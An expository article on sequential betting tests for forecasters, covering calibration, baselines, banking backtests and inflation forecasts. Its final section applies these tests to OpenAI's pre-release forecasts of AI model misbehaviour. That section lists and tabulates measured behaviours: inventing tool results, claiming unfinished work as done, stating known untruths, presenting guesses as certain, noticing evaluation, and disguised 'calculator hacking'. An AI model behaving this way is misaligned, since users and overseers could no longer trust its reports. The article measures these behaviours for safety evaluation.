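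They then repeated Rouder's simulation for a common Bayesian t-test, but fixed the true effect at a plausible value (0.3 standard deviations) instead of drawing it from the prior. With a fixed sample size, the odds were slightly off. When they stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, with the same limit of 25 observations, the odds in the data sets that stopped early were on average considerably too high. In a test comparing two proportions, the odds were roughly right with fixed sample sizes but not with optional stopping.

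Some default priors have a more basic problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. In one popular method for regression, the prior changes if a researcher adds three pots of wheat to an experiment with twenty. A researcher who planned for 40 pots but looks at the results after 23 has to choose between the prior for 23 pots and the prior for 40, which give different answers. It is unclear what it would mean for such a method to cope with optional stopping.

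These findings concern whether the odds are accurate, not the false alarm rate. A Bayes factor can be used to control the false alarm rate if it is an e-value. Every Bayes factor is an e-value when the null hypothesis is a single distribution. Most are not when the null hypothesis allows a range of possibilities, as Grünwald and colleagues explain, because averaging over those possibilities guarantees an expected value of 1 only on average over the prior, not for each possibility.

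Yes/no calls show how serious this can be. Suppose a tester's null hypothesis is "right at most half the time", with all rates from 0 to 50% equally likely, and the alternative is "right more than half the time", with all rates from 50% to 100% equally likely. After one call, the Bayes factor is 3 if the call was right and 1/3 if it was wrong, so its expected value for a coin-flipper is 1.67. After 8 right calls out of 10 it is 29.6, compared with 4.0 against exactly 50%. It is so much larger because most of the forecasters in this null hypothesis are much worse than a coin, and 8 out of 10 is very strong evidence against them. If the tester watches this Bayes factor for long enough, it will exceed 20 for any coin-flipping forecaster, for the same reason that repeated significance tests eventually reject a true null hypothesis. A Bayesian who believes that unskilled forecasters are spread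 evenly between 0 and 50% has made no mistake, but people who worry about unskilled forecasters usually have the coin-flipper in mind.

A few Bayes factors with broad null hypotheses are safe, including the Bayesian t-test. Its null hypothesis allows any amount of measurement noise. Because the test gives the same answer whatever the units of measurement, a particular standard prior for the noise makes the guarantee hold at every noise level. De Heide and Grünwald also list the default Bayes factors for analysis of variance and regression as safe in this sense. The default test for comparing two proportions is not safe, which matters for anyone comparing how often two AI models misbehave.

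The t-test is safe in this sense, but its odds are inaccurate when the true effect is fixed. It can still be a good test. A 2017 simulation study by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues found that the Bayesian t-test with optional stopping needed considerably fewer observations on average than an ordinary t-test with the same error rates.

Grünwald and colleagues also show that, under weak conditions, any prior on the alternative hypothesis has a matching prior on the null hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor an e-value, and that this e-value has the fastest expected growth. The matching prior can look very odd as a statement of belief. For the yes/no calls, it puts all its weight on a success rate of 50%, the case in the null hypothesis that is hardest to tell apart from a skilled forecaster. With that prior, the Bayes factor for 8 right out of 10 is again 4.0.

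## Deciding which claim about the forecaster to test

Betting can only provide evidence against a claim. A tester who makes no money has learned little, because the null hypothesis may be true, the record may be short, or she may have picked a poor stake. The null hypothesis therefore has to be the opposite of what she hopes to conclude. To conclude that a forecaster deserves trust, she must bet against the hypothesis "this forecaster is no better than the baseline" and win.

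Passing a test of the claim "this forecaster is sound" is little reason to trust the forecaster when the record is short, because the test often fails to reject even a badly overconfident forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of five independent events that each have a 50% chance of happening. An ordinary 5% test of the stated 90% rejects it if two or fewer of the events occur. (Rejecting at three as well would exceed the 5% limit, since three or fewer would occur 8% of the time even if 90% were correct.) The forecaster therefore passes half the time. If each event instead has a 70% chance of happening, the forecaster passes 84% of the time.

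Banking supervisors have run into the same difficulty. Banks forecast their own risk, for example by naming a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors compare these forecasts with actual losses. The traditional check, called a backtest, takes as its null hypothesis that the bank's procedure is correct. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, point out that passing is reassuring only if the supervisor can control the test's power, its chance of catching a bad procedure. This is practically never possible, because a procedure can be wrong in too many ways.

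A forecast can also be correct but not worth having. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated 250 days of returns whose average changed from day to day. One model used each day's average, and the other used only the long-run spread of returns. The cruder model's stated risks were right over the long run, so traditional backtests tended to accept it even though a better model was available. Any backtest of this kind has this weakness, because it checks a forecast only against the information used to make it.

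They suggest comparing the bank's model with a standard one, under the null hypothesis that the bank's model is no better. This moves the burden of proof from the supervisor, who had to show that the model was bad, to the bank, which has to show that it is better. Medicines regulators already work this way when they ask for a trial against an existing treatment.

### Four null hypotheses

"No better than the baseline" can mean several things, and the tester has to pick one.

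| Null hypothesis | What she may say after rejecting it |
|---|---|
| The baseline's probabilities are exactly right | The baseline is wrong somewhere |
| The baseline is at least as accurate on every prediction (strong null) | The forecaster was more accurate on at least some predictions |
| The baseline is at least as accurate on average so far (weak null) | The forecaster has been more accurate on average up to now |
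| The forecaster's average advantage is below a stated margin (margin null) | The forecaster has been better by at least that margin |

Rejecting the baseline's exact probabilities is the easiest of these and shows the least. Suppose the baseline says 50%, the forecaster says 90%, and the true rate is 65%. A tester who suspects 65% bets 30% of her wealth on each event occurring, and her wealth will typically reach 20 after about 66 events. She can then reject 50%, but the baseline still has the better Brier score, because it was off by 15 percentage points and the forecaster by 25.

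A bet placed only in the forecaster's direction shows slightly more. Henzi and Ziegel show that such a bet is fair for any true probability that equals the baseline or lies on the opposite side of it from the forecast. Winning therefore means that the forecaster was right, at least sometimes, to move away from the baseline in that direction, though it may have moved much too far.

The strong null has a similar gap. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster who is slightly better than its rival every seventh day and much worse on the other six. The strong null is false, so a powerful test will eventually reject it, and a careless reader will conclude that the worse forecaster is better. Something like this may have happened with rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport. Henzi and Ziegel compared two statistical methods for these forecasts and got an e-value over 100 against the strong null. When Choe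 and Ramdas compared the same methods under the weak null, the evidence stayed below their threshold of 20. One method was better at some point between 2012 and 2017, but they couldn't say that it was better on average.

Still, the strong null is sometimes the right one. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, recommend it when the predictions are all alike, or when one forecaster has all the other's information and more, and uses it well. Suppose a developer draws prompts at random from one pool and runs them all on one new model, and each forecaster uses the same probability for every prompt. One forecaster's expected advantage over the other is then the same on every prompt, so an advantage on some prompts means an advantage on all of them. We should not expect this across different behaviours and models. A forecaster might be good at predicting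 how often models invent sources and bad at predicting how often they claim to have run tests.

A tester who suspects such a pattern can restrict the claim to one kind of prediction and stake nothing on the rest. Henzi and Ziegel require that she can tell which predictions qualify when the forecast is made. She can therefore restrict the claim to predictions about invented sources, but not to predictions where the rate turned out to change a lot, because she learns that only afterwards.

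The weak null is the natural choice for most claims that a forecaster can be trusted, but a claim about performance "on average so far" needs a date because the best forecaster can change. Arnold and colleagues simulated three forecasters: one that got steadily worse, one with constant error and one that improved. Judged by average performance to date, the worsening forecaster was best for the first 153 steps, the constant one until about step 550, and the improving one after that. Each verdict was correct at the time. Rejecting the weak null supports a claim about the record up to that point, and a claim about the next model also requires assuming that the future will resemble the past.

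### How much better is better enough?

A tester may want a margin because, with enough data, they can be nearly certain of a difference too small to change anyone's decision. Choe and Ramdas compared betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts over ten years of baseball. The e-value against the hypothesis that the odds were no better was 2,979, which is very strong evidence, but the odds' average advantage in Brier score was only between 0.0006 and 0.0027. A forecaster who is always five percentage points away from the true probability scores 0.0025 worse on average than one who always gives the true probability, so even the upper end of that range is a small improvement.

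A margin makes the test harder to pass. In the earlier example of 40 prompts, the forecaster's expected advantage was 0.05 − 0.2π, where π is the true rate of misbehaviour, and the null hypothesis was that π is at least 25%. If the developer requires an advantage of at least 0.005, the null hypothesis becomes that π is above 22.5%. The p-value for five misbehaviours then rises from 4.3% to 8.7%, so the forecaster no longer passes. The margin must also be achievable. If the true rate is exactly the 20% the forecaster predicted, the expected advantage is only 0.01, so a margin of 0.02 would be too large even for a perfect forecast.

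Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, doubt that anyone can usually justify the choice of margin. They study the opposite problem, in which an analyst wants to show that an effect is too small to matter and regulators require her to say in advance how small is small enough. The statistical guarantee then covers only that margin, which may be hard to defend. They would rather she reported the smallest margin that the data support at a chosen confidence level. For a forecaster, the equivalent is to report a lower bound on its advantage, such as the 0.0006 for the betting odds, and let each reader decide whether that is enough.

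Critics have replied that when the data choose the margin, the null hypothesis is certain to be rejected. One of them argued in 2003 that repeating the experiment would reject it only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the better statement is the one that helps the decision-maker, and a bound helps with more decisions than a test of a single margin. They accept a fixed margin when the decision depends on one threshold. That seems right for forecasters too. A developer who will drop an expensive manual review if the forecaster's advantage exceeds some figure should write down that figure and test it, while the bound is more useful to everyone else. Choosing the most flattering bound from several confidence levels breaks an ordinary guarantee, but Koobs and Koning show that bounds derived from e-values allow for it.

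### The baseline decides how much a success is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of five events, and all five occur. The tester bets using likelihood ratios, here the forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the baseline's. If the baseline said 50%, each success multiplies her wealth by 1.8, and after five she has 18.9, just short of the threshold of 20. If the baseline said 80%, each success multiplies it by 1.125, and she has 1.8. With the same forecasts and outcomes, she needs one more success to pass the threshold against the 50% baseline and 21 more against the 80% baseline.

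One failure multiplies her wealth by 0.2 against the 50% baseline and by 0.5 against the 80% baseline. If the correct probability is 90%, her wealth should reach 20 after about 8 events against the 50% baseline and about 82 against the 80% baseline.

The weak baseline is quicker partly because a forecaster can beat it without improving on the past rate. Suppose these events happen 80% of the time, as past records show. A forecaster who says 90% is then worse than someone who just quotes the past rate. But against a baseline of 50%, the bets still make money on average, and the tester will typically reach 20 after about 20 events, having shown only that the events are more likely than not, which was already clear from the records.

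A baseline should be the best simple prediction that people could make without the forecaster. For the behaviour of a new AI model, that is usually the previous model's rate. The same forecaster can beat one baseline and lose to another. Over the ten seasons of baseball, FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score was about 0.0075 better than that of a constant 50% forecast and about 0.0016 worse than that of the betting odds. A more sophisticated baseline is not necessarily harder to beat. One forecasting algorithm that Choe and Ramdas used as a baseline trailed the odds by more than the constant 50% forecast did.

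*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI predicts a new model's misbehaviour by simulating its use, and reports that this outperformed baselines built from adversarially selected production data. Conversations picked because they were likely to cause trouble will probably overstate the ordinary rate of trouble, so a baseline built from them is easier to beat than a forecast of "same as the last model". The simulation's advantage was substantial for categories whose frequency had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but nobody knows which categories those are until the outcomes are in. To test such a claim as the results arrive, a tester would have to define the group beforehand, for example as the categories where the forecaster predicts a change that large.

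If people disagree about the right baseline, the tester can run a separate bet against each one, keep the threshold at 20, and claim success only when every bet has reached it. A forecaster that is no better than one of the baselines has at most a 5% chance of passing the test against that baseline, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The tester can't run several tests and report only the one that worked.

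### One test for trust and one for distrust

A bet against the claim that the forecaster is no better than the baseline can't show that the forecaster has failed. Losing money isn't evidence that the forecaster is bad, because a tester who stakes too much loses money even on a skilled one.

To find out whether a forecaster is worse than the baseline, she needs a second bet, with its own pot of money, against the claim that the forecaster is at least as good as the baseline. Suppose the forecaster gets 30 of 50 yes/no calls right. On each call, she stakes 0.2 of the first pot on the forecaster being right and 0.2 of the second on the forecaster being wrong. The pot for trust then stands at 2.7 and the pot for distrust at 0.05. Neither is near its threshold, so she can't yet recommend the forecaster or warn against it.

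Choe and Ramdas set the threshold at 40 for each of the two tests, which gives each a false alarm rate of 2.5%. With thresholds of 20, a forecaster exactly as good as the baseline could have up to a 10% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The higher threshold takes longer to reach. At a stake of 0.2, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time needs about 183 calls to reach 40, compared with 149 to reach 20.

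Fissler and colleagues colour the three possible results green, yellow and red, after the zones that banking supervisors use. Yellow means that the tester can reject neither claim. In their simulation, the model given each day's average was better than the standard one. After 250 days it was green about 88% of the time, yellow about 12% and never red. Someone who presumes that forecasters are sound will accept a yellow one, while someone who wants forecasters to earn trust will keep using the baseline. The data can't settle this choice, so people should make it before they see a yellow result. Forecasters of AI behaviour may stay yellow for years, because so few models are released.

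### What to write down before the first outcome

The betting guarantee requires only that the tester fix each stake before she sees the outcome it concerns. Outsiders can't check that she did, or that she hasn't swapped baselines along the way, unless she has written the following down:

- The claim, meaning which null hypothesis she will bet against, any margin, and the thresholds for trust and distrust.
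- The baseline, as a rule that produces a number for every prediction. "The previous model's rate" also needs an instruction for behaviours that nobody measured in the previous model.
- The scoring rule. If it is the logarithmic score, she should say what happens to forecasts of 0% and 100%, because a single wrong one has an infinitely bad score and would wipe out a bet on likelihood ratios. She might cap them at 1% and 99%, for example.
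- The stake rule, which may respond to past results. Caution pays here. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, a tester who bet as if the forecaster's probabilities were exactly right detected real advantages less often than one who assumed that the truth lay closer to the baseline.
- The list of predictions that count. She can add to it at any time, as long as each prediction goes on the list before anyone knows its outcome, and nothing comes off it afterwards.
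- How each prediction will be resolved, which includes who decides whether a response counts as misbehaviour, from what data and by what date. If the developer cancels a model, she can treat the stake as zero and leave her wealth unchanged. This is safe only if the reason for the cancellation has nothing to do with how the prediction was turning out.

The list doesn't need to include the number of predictions or the dates when she will look at the results, because the guarantee holds whatever they are.

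## Testing whether stated probabilities match outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. To test this, a tester can bet against the forecaster's own probabilities instead of a baseline's. Her null hypothesis is that each stated probability is correct given the record so far, and she bets that the outcomes will depart from these probabilities.

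Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of 20 events whose outcomes arrive one at a time, and 5 of them happen. The tester suspected from the start that the true rate was 25%. Each outcome multiplies her wealth by the probability she gave it divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. This factor is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 if the event happens and 0.75/0.90 ≈ 0.833 if it doesn't. The bet is fair if the forecaster is right, because the expected factor is then 0.10 × (0.25/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.75/0.90) = 1. After all 20 events, her wealth is 2.5⁵ × 0.833¹⁵, or about 6.3, which is some evidence against the forecaster but well below the threshold of 20.

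Her guess of 25% was lucky because it exactly matched the observed rate, and no other fixed guess would have left her with more. A guess of 15% would have left her with 3.2, and a guess of 5% with 0.07. A tester with no idea of the true rate could estimate it from the record with the smoothed plug-in method, but she would end with only 1.5, whatever the order of the outcomes.

A tester can stake too much here too. If a forecaster says 10% and the events happen 15% of the time, the forecast is wrong, but a tester who bets as if the rate were 25% will still lose money in the long run.

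Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a forecaster is overconfident, so that events given 10% happen 25% of the time and events given 90% happen 75% of the time. With equally many of each, the average forecast is 50% and half of all events happen, so comparing the two shows no error. A tester who suspects overconfidence bets on 25% in the first group and 75% in the second, and will typically reach 20 after about 32 events.

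Multiplying these results would be wrong if all 20 events concerned one AI model and tended to happen together.

### Forecasts of a whole range of outcomes

Many forecasts give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as next month's inflation or the rate at which a new model will invent sources. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the betting test to these forecasts.

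They first turn each outcome into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the outcome falls at the forecast's 90th percentile, the number is 0.9. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, half fall below the median, and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. (For forecasts that put a lump of probability on a single value, such as no rain, a random draw spreads the PIT across the lump.)

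A histogram of the PIT values shows what kind of error the forecaster makes:

- If the forecasts are too low, outcomes land high in the distribution and the histogram leans to the right. If they are too high, it leans to the left.
- If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the extremes and the histogram is U-shaped.
- If the forecasts are too wide, outcomes crowd into the middle and the histogram has a hump.

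Weather services often produce an ensemble, typically 20 to 50 runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions. The tester ranks the actual outcome among the runs. With 50 runs there are 51 possible ranks, all equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated.

Betting on PIT values is simple because every probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet. If the values are evenly spread, the expected payoff is the area under the density, which is 1. A tester who thinks the forecasts are too low might use the density 2z, which pays 1.8 for a PIT value of 0.9 and 0.4 for a value of 0.2.

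She usually doesn't know what is wrong with the forecasts, so she learns it from the record. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel use the beta family of densities,

f(z) = z^(a−1) (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area equal 1. Depending on a and b, the density can lean either way, form a U or form a hump, and a = b = 1 corresponds to not betting. Before each outcome the tester chooses the a and b that best fit all the earlier PIT values, and bets with that density. She sits out the first ten outcomes, because estimates from so few values are unstable. With plenty of data she can drop the beta family and use a smoothed histogram of the past values as her bet.

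If the forecaster gives only a few quantiles, such as a median and the ends of a 90% interval, the tester can use half her money to bet that outcomes fall too high and half to bet that they fall too low.

In simulations with 360 forecasts, this betting test was about as powerful overall as ordinary tests, but only when the tester could stop as soon as her wealth reached 20. If she looked only at her final wealth, it was less powerful. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the PIT values and an even spread, was better at detecting forecasts that were consistently too high or too low. The betting test was better at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow.

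### Reading the curve

A rising wealth curve shows that outcomes are departing from the forecasts in the way the tester currently expects. A falling curve could mean either that the forecasts are calibrated or that they have started to fail in a way she isn't betting on.

Suppose the forecaster always says 10%, and 10 of the first 40 events happen but none of the next 40. The tester who bets on 25% has a wealth of 40 after the first half and 0.03 after the second. Over the whole record, 10 of 80 events happened, close to the 8 implied by the forecaster's probabilities. But the forecaster was not calibrated in either half, and the tester could validly reject calibration when her wealth passed 20.

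Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel found this pattern when they tested forecasts of temperature, wind and rain for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to early 2014. At Schwerin, the PIT histogram for the next day's wind speed looked almost flat over the whole period. The tester's wealth was above 10 million at the end of 2011 but had fallen close to zero by early 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, and the tester lost her money by betting on the old bias she had learned.

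The wealth curves for other stations were simpler. At Helgoland, wealth rose only in the first half of each year, because the temperature forecasts were biased only from January to June. The forecasters had fitted one correction for April to September and another for October to March, which missed this pattern. In Mannheim, wealth from betting against two-day rain forecasts climbed steadily to about 100,000, and the forecasts were too narrow throughout.

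When a curve changes direction, the tester can compare the recent PIT values with the density she has been betting on. If the values are evenly spread, the forecasts have probably improved. If they are uneven in a new way, the forecaster is making a new kind of error.

### Inflation forecasts

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to monthly inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They ran nine forecasting models over past data, giving each only the information up to the month of the forecast, and tested forecasts for 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The test periods all end in April 2025 and contain 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area.

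The table shows the highest wealth the tester reached against six of the models at one month ahead, with the p-value of an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full record in brackets. The study treats a wealth of about 100 as a clear rejection.

| Model | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last month | 1,870 (0.16) | 1,210 (0.66) | 2.1 (0.20) |
| Average of last 20 months | 2 × 10³⁴ (<0.001) | 3 × 10⁷ (0.15) | 3 × 10⁹ (0.02) |
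| ARIMA (predicts the change from the previous change) | 18,200 (0.26) | 200 (0.52) | 1.4 (0.11) |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 6 × 10³⁰ (0.31) | 5 × 10²⁹ (0.16) | 20,000 (0.97) |
| Dynamic factor model | 97,000 (0.10) | 2 × 10⁷ (0.82) | 1.4 (0.06) |
| Distributional random forest | 5 × 10¹⁴ (<0.001) | 113 (0.004) | 1 × 10⁷ (<0.001) |

The vector autoregression predicts about 20 economic series together, and its row shows one of three versions. The factor model summarises such series in a few common trends, and the random forest is a machine-learning method. Wealth passed 100 in 15 of the 18 cases, while the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.01 or less in only four. Some of this gap probably comes from using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as the ordinary test, because it is weak at detecting forecasts that are too narrow, the main fault of the vector autoregressions.

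The timing of the rejections is more informative. Most of the evidence against the US vector autoregressions came during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. In the euro area, the wealth from betting against the factor model stayed near 1 for most of the period, then rose sharply from late 2022, when inflation moved far more than the forecasts allowed. The ordinary test on the full record did not reject that model (p = 0.82), because the years when it was calibrated outweighed the years when it was not.

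The US factor model shows the same problem as Schwerin. Its forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, and the tester's wealth rose. In the early 2000s they were too narrow, and wealth fell because the tester was still betting that they were too wide.

Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models were surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons. Their results for Switzerland are consistent with this, but their tests reject calibration for both the ARIMA and the same-as-last-month forecasts for the United States one month ahead.

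The method loses power at longer horizons, where forecasts overlap and the tester has to split the record and apply a stricter threshold. For US forecasts a year ahead, the tester's wealth against the same-as-last-month model never exceeded 40, while the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.003. That p-value is doubtful because the ordinary test assumes independent PIT values.

### Banks' risk forecasts

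Banking supervisors care only about banks understating their risk, because a bank that does so may fail. A bank that overstates its risk only holds more capital than it needs. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, designed a one-sided bet to detect understatement.

A bank reports two numbers each day. The Value-at-Risk is a loss that it expects to exceed on only, say, 2.5% of days, and the Expected Shortfall is the average loss on those worst days. Write z for the first, r for the second and x for the actual loss. The bet pays nothing if x is below z, and otherwise pays

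(x − z) / (0.025 × (r − z)).

If the bank's numbers are right, the expected payoff is 1, because losses exceed z on 2.5% of days, by r − z on average. Suppose the bank reports z = 3% and r = 4%, and the supervisor puts 2% of her wealth on this bet. If the bank loses 3% or less that day, she loses her stake. If the bank loses 5%, the bet pays 80 times her stake, and her wealth grows by a factor of 0.98 + 0.02 × 80 = 2.58.

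The tester uses past data to set her stake, which is usually below 10%. The method doesn't require knowing how the bank produced its numbers. In one simulation, it took up to about 30 trading days longer to detect a change in risk than a method that assumed a particular model of the losses.

Wang and colleagues propose alerts at a wealth of 2, 5 and 10. These low thresholds guarantee false alarm rates of at most 50%, 20% and 10%. The simulated rates were lower. When the bank's forecasts were exactly right, 11.9% of 500-day records reached 2 and 0.5% reached 10. When the bank wrongly assumed that shocks followed a normal distribution, 88% reached 10.

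They then tested risk forecasts for the NASDAQ stock index from January 2005. Forecasts that assumed normal shocks set off the three alerts after 540, 610 and 713 trading days, roughly between early and late 2007. Forecasts that allowed for lopsided shocks and extreme losses set off the first alert on the same day but didn't set off the alert at 10 until day 2,889. When they raised those forecasts by 10%, no alert went off in 17 years.

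A bank could exploit a supervisor who uses past results to set her bets against its forecasts. If it overstates its risk for a few years, she learns to bet almost nothing, and the bank can then start understating its risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that she learn from only the last 250 or 500 days, so that the years of overstatement drop out of her estimate. She can also wait to see the day's forecast before she sets her bet.

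### Passing without knowing anything

Theorists have shown that a forecaster can pass calibration tests without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. Someone who knows nothing about baseball can say 50% for a home win in every game, and he will be calibrated if home teams win about half their games. If they win somewhat more often, he can move his forecast towards the rate so far. A forecaster who correctly says 65% for half the games and 35% for the rest has a better Brier score (0.2275 against 0.25). But both are calibrated, so a test that only compares stated probabilities with frequencies does not distinguish them.

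Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who can randomise his forecasts can be calibrated in the long run, however irregular the outcomes. Without randomness, he can't always manage it. Suppose a baseball league makes the home team win whenever he gives it less than a 50% chance and lose whenever he gives it 50% or more. His forecasts would be on the wrong side of the result every day. He can escape by tossing a coin to choose between, say, 49% and 51%. The league has to settle the result without knowing which he will say, so it can't keep putting the result on the wrong side of his forecast.

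Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that looks only at the forecasts made and the outcomes, and that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the outcomes:

1. Suppose that the opponent picks the outcomes by some random process, and the forecaster knows the process. He can state its true probabilities and will probably pass, because the test rarely rejects correct forecasts.
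2. He therefore has a good reply to every process that the opponent might use.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if both players can randomise, it doesn't matter who has to reveal a strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against every possible sequence of outcomes.

In a betting test of calibration, a tester who rejects the forecasts when her wealth reaches 20 times its starting value has at most a 5% chance of rejecting correct ones. A forecaster who knows her betting rule but nothing about the events being forecast can therefore have about a 95% chance of passing.

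The defect matters most when payment depends on the test. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a client who pays an expert for a forecast and fines him if it fails the test. The fine must be small enough that experts who know the truth will accept the small risk of failing by bad luck. But an expert who knows nothing can pass as often as an informed one, so the same contract attracts him too.

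### Ways around the theorem

Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that ignorant forecasters can't always pass. The forecaster must submit a complete theory before any data arrive, including what he would predict after every possible sequence of outcomes, which is a lot to ask of a person. The test guarantees that every way of generating theories at random will fail the test on many sequences, but not that one of those sequences is likely to occur.

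The tester can also assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Under that assumption, *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate, but no such test exists when the record is finite.

A more practical reply is to compare forecasters. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, showed that an ignorant forecaster is much easier to expose when compared with a rival who knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes, which amounts to a likelihood-ratio bet with the rival in place of the baseline. Feinberg and Stewart check each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the rival made. For example, if the home team won 65% of the games where the rival said 65%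 and the ignorant forecaster said 50%, the ignorant forecaster fails the check. Winning such a comparison doesn't show that a forecaster knows much, because the rival may be ignorant too.

Sandroni's result also doesn't apply to betting against a baseline, because a forecaster who knows the truth will often fail such a test when the baseline is right too. If the baseline's probabilities are exactly right, no strategy gives a forecaster more than a 5% chance of driving the tester's wealth to 20.

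In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra pointed out that the theorem shows the ignorant forecaster has a strategy, but not that he can compute it. They constructed a test that he could pass only by solving problems thought to be too hard for any practical computer. This is little help to someone using an ordinary calibration test, which he can pass without much computing power.

In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer turned the problem into a method they called defensive forecasting. Suppose the tester's gain on an event is S(p)(y − p), where p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S(p) is the amount she bets. If S changes smoothly with p, the forecaster looks for a p at which she bets nothing and announces it. If she would bet on the event at every p, he says 100%, and if she would bet against it at every p, he says 0%. She can't make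 money in any of these cases.

The defensive forecaster would have said 25% each time against the tester who suspected 25%, leaving her wealth at 1. If she learns from the record, he copies her estimate. But if she also looks at which pitcher is starting, he has to use that information too, or she will make money from his mistakes. Defensive forecasts can therefore be good if the tester uses good information. Defensive forecasting works only if he knows her betting rule, so a tester who writes her rule down in advance can keep it from him by depositing it with a third party until the outcomes are known.

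The danger exists even when no one is trying to deceive. Forecasters routinely adjust their probabilities to match past frequencies, which improves calibration without adding any knowledge of the events. Someone who gives each of a model's faults a 10% chance of getting worse with each release, because that is the usual rate, may be well calibrated but can't say which faults to look at.

Choosing a forecaster on calibration alone can also mean choosing the less accurate one. For euro-area inflation three months ahead, the tester's wealth never rose above about 6 against the random forest but reached about 10¹⁴ against the factor model. Grob and colleagues scored both with a version of the Brier score for whole distributions, where lower is better, and the factor model scored 0.42 and the random forest 0.64. The factor model's forecasts were too narrow when inflation surged, which is a good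 reason to widen them, but they were still closer to the outcomes than the random forest's.

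## Applying the test across successive AI model releases

Forecasters of baseball, rain and inflation see their outcomes arrive one at a time, often in the hundreds or thousands. Forecasters of AI model behaviour get a new model every few months, and each release settles a batch of forecasts at once. OpenAI has published the most detailed record of such forecasts so far. How strong the evidence in that record looks depends on what the tester counts as one bet.

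### How OpenAI made its forecasts

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT by replaying old conversations. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, grades that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If 20 out of 100,000 simulated replies are hateful, they forecast the same rate for real replies. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. The forecasts exclude business customers, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

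They track 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content: harassment, hate, extremism, violence, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, encouraging emotional dependence, and reinforcing delusions. The other nine concern the model's conduct:

- inventing the results of tools
- stating things as fact that its own reasoning marks as untrue
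- presenting guesses as certain
- claiming to have finished work that it hasn't
- claiming to be working in the background
- claiming real-world experiences
- asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task
- remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested
- "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search

The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The baseline is the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, and all figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

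| Category | Baseline | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating untruths as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it predicted a rate of calculator hacking 21 times lower than the real one, a much larger error than the baseline's. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, the forecasts were still wrong in the same categories. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

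For GPT-5.4, the forecast was only slightly more accurate than the baseline. Across all 20 categories, it typically missed by a factor of about 1.75, compared with about 1.80 for the baseline (geometric means calculated from the published rates).

### One forecast, three p-values

On 6 March 2026 the team deposited its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry, together with three hypotheses:

- The simulation is more accurate than the previous model's rate.
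- The simulation is more accurate than a forecast based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This comparison is possible for only nine of the content categories.
- No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

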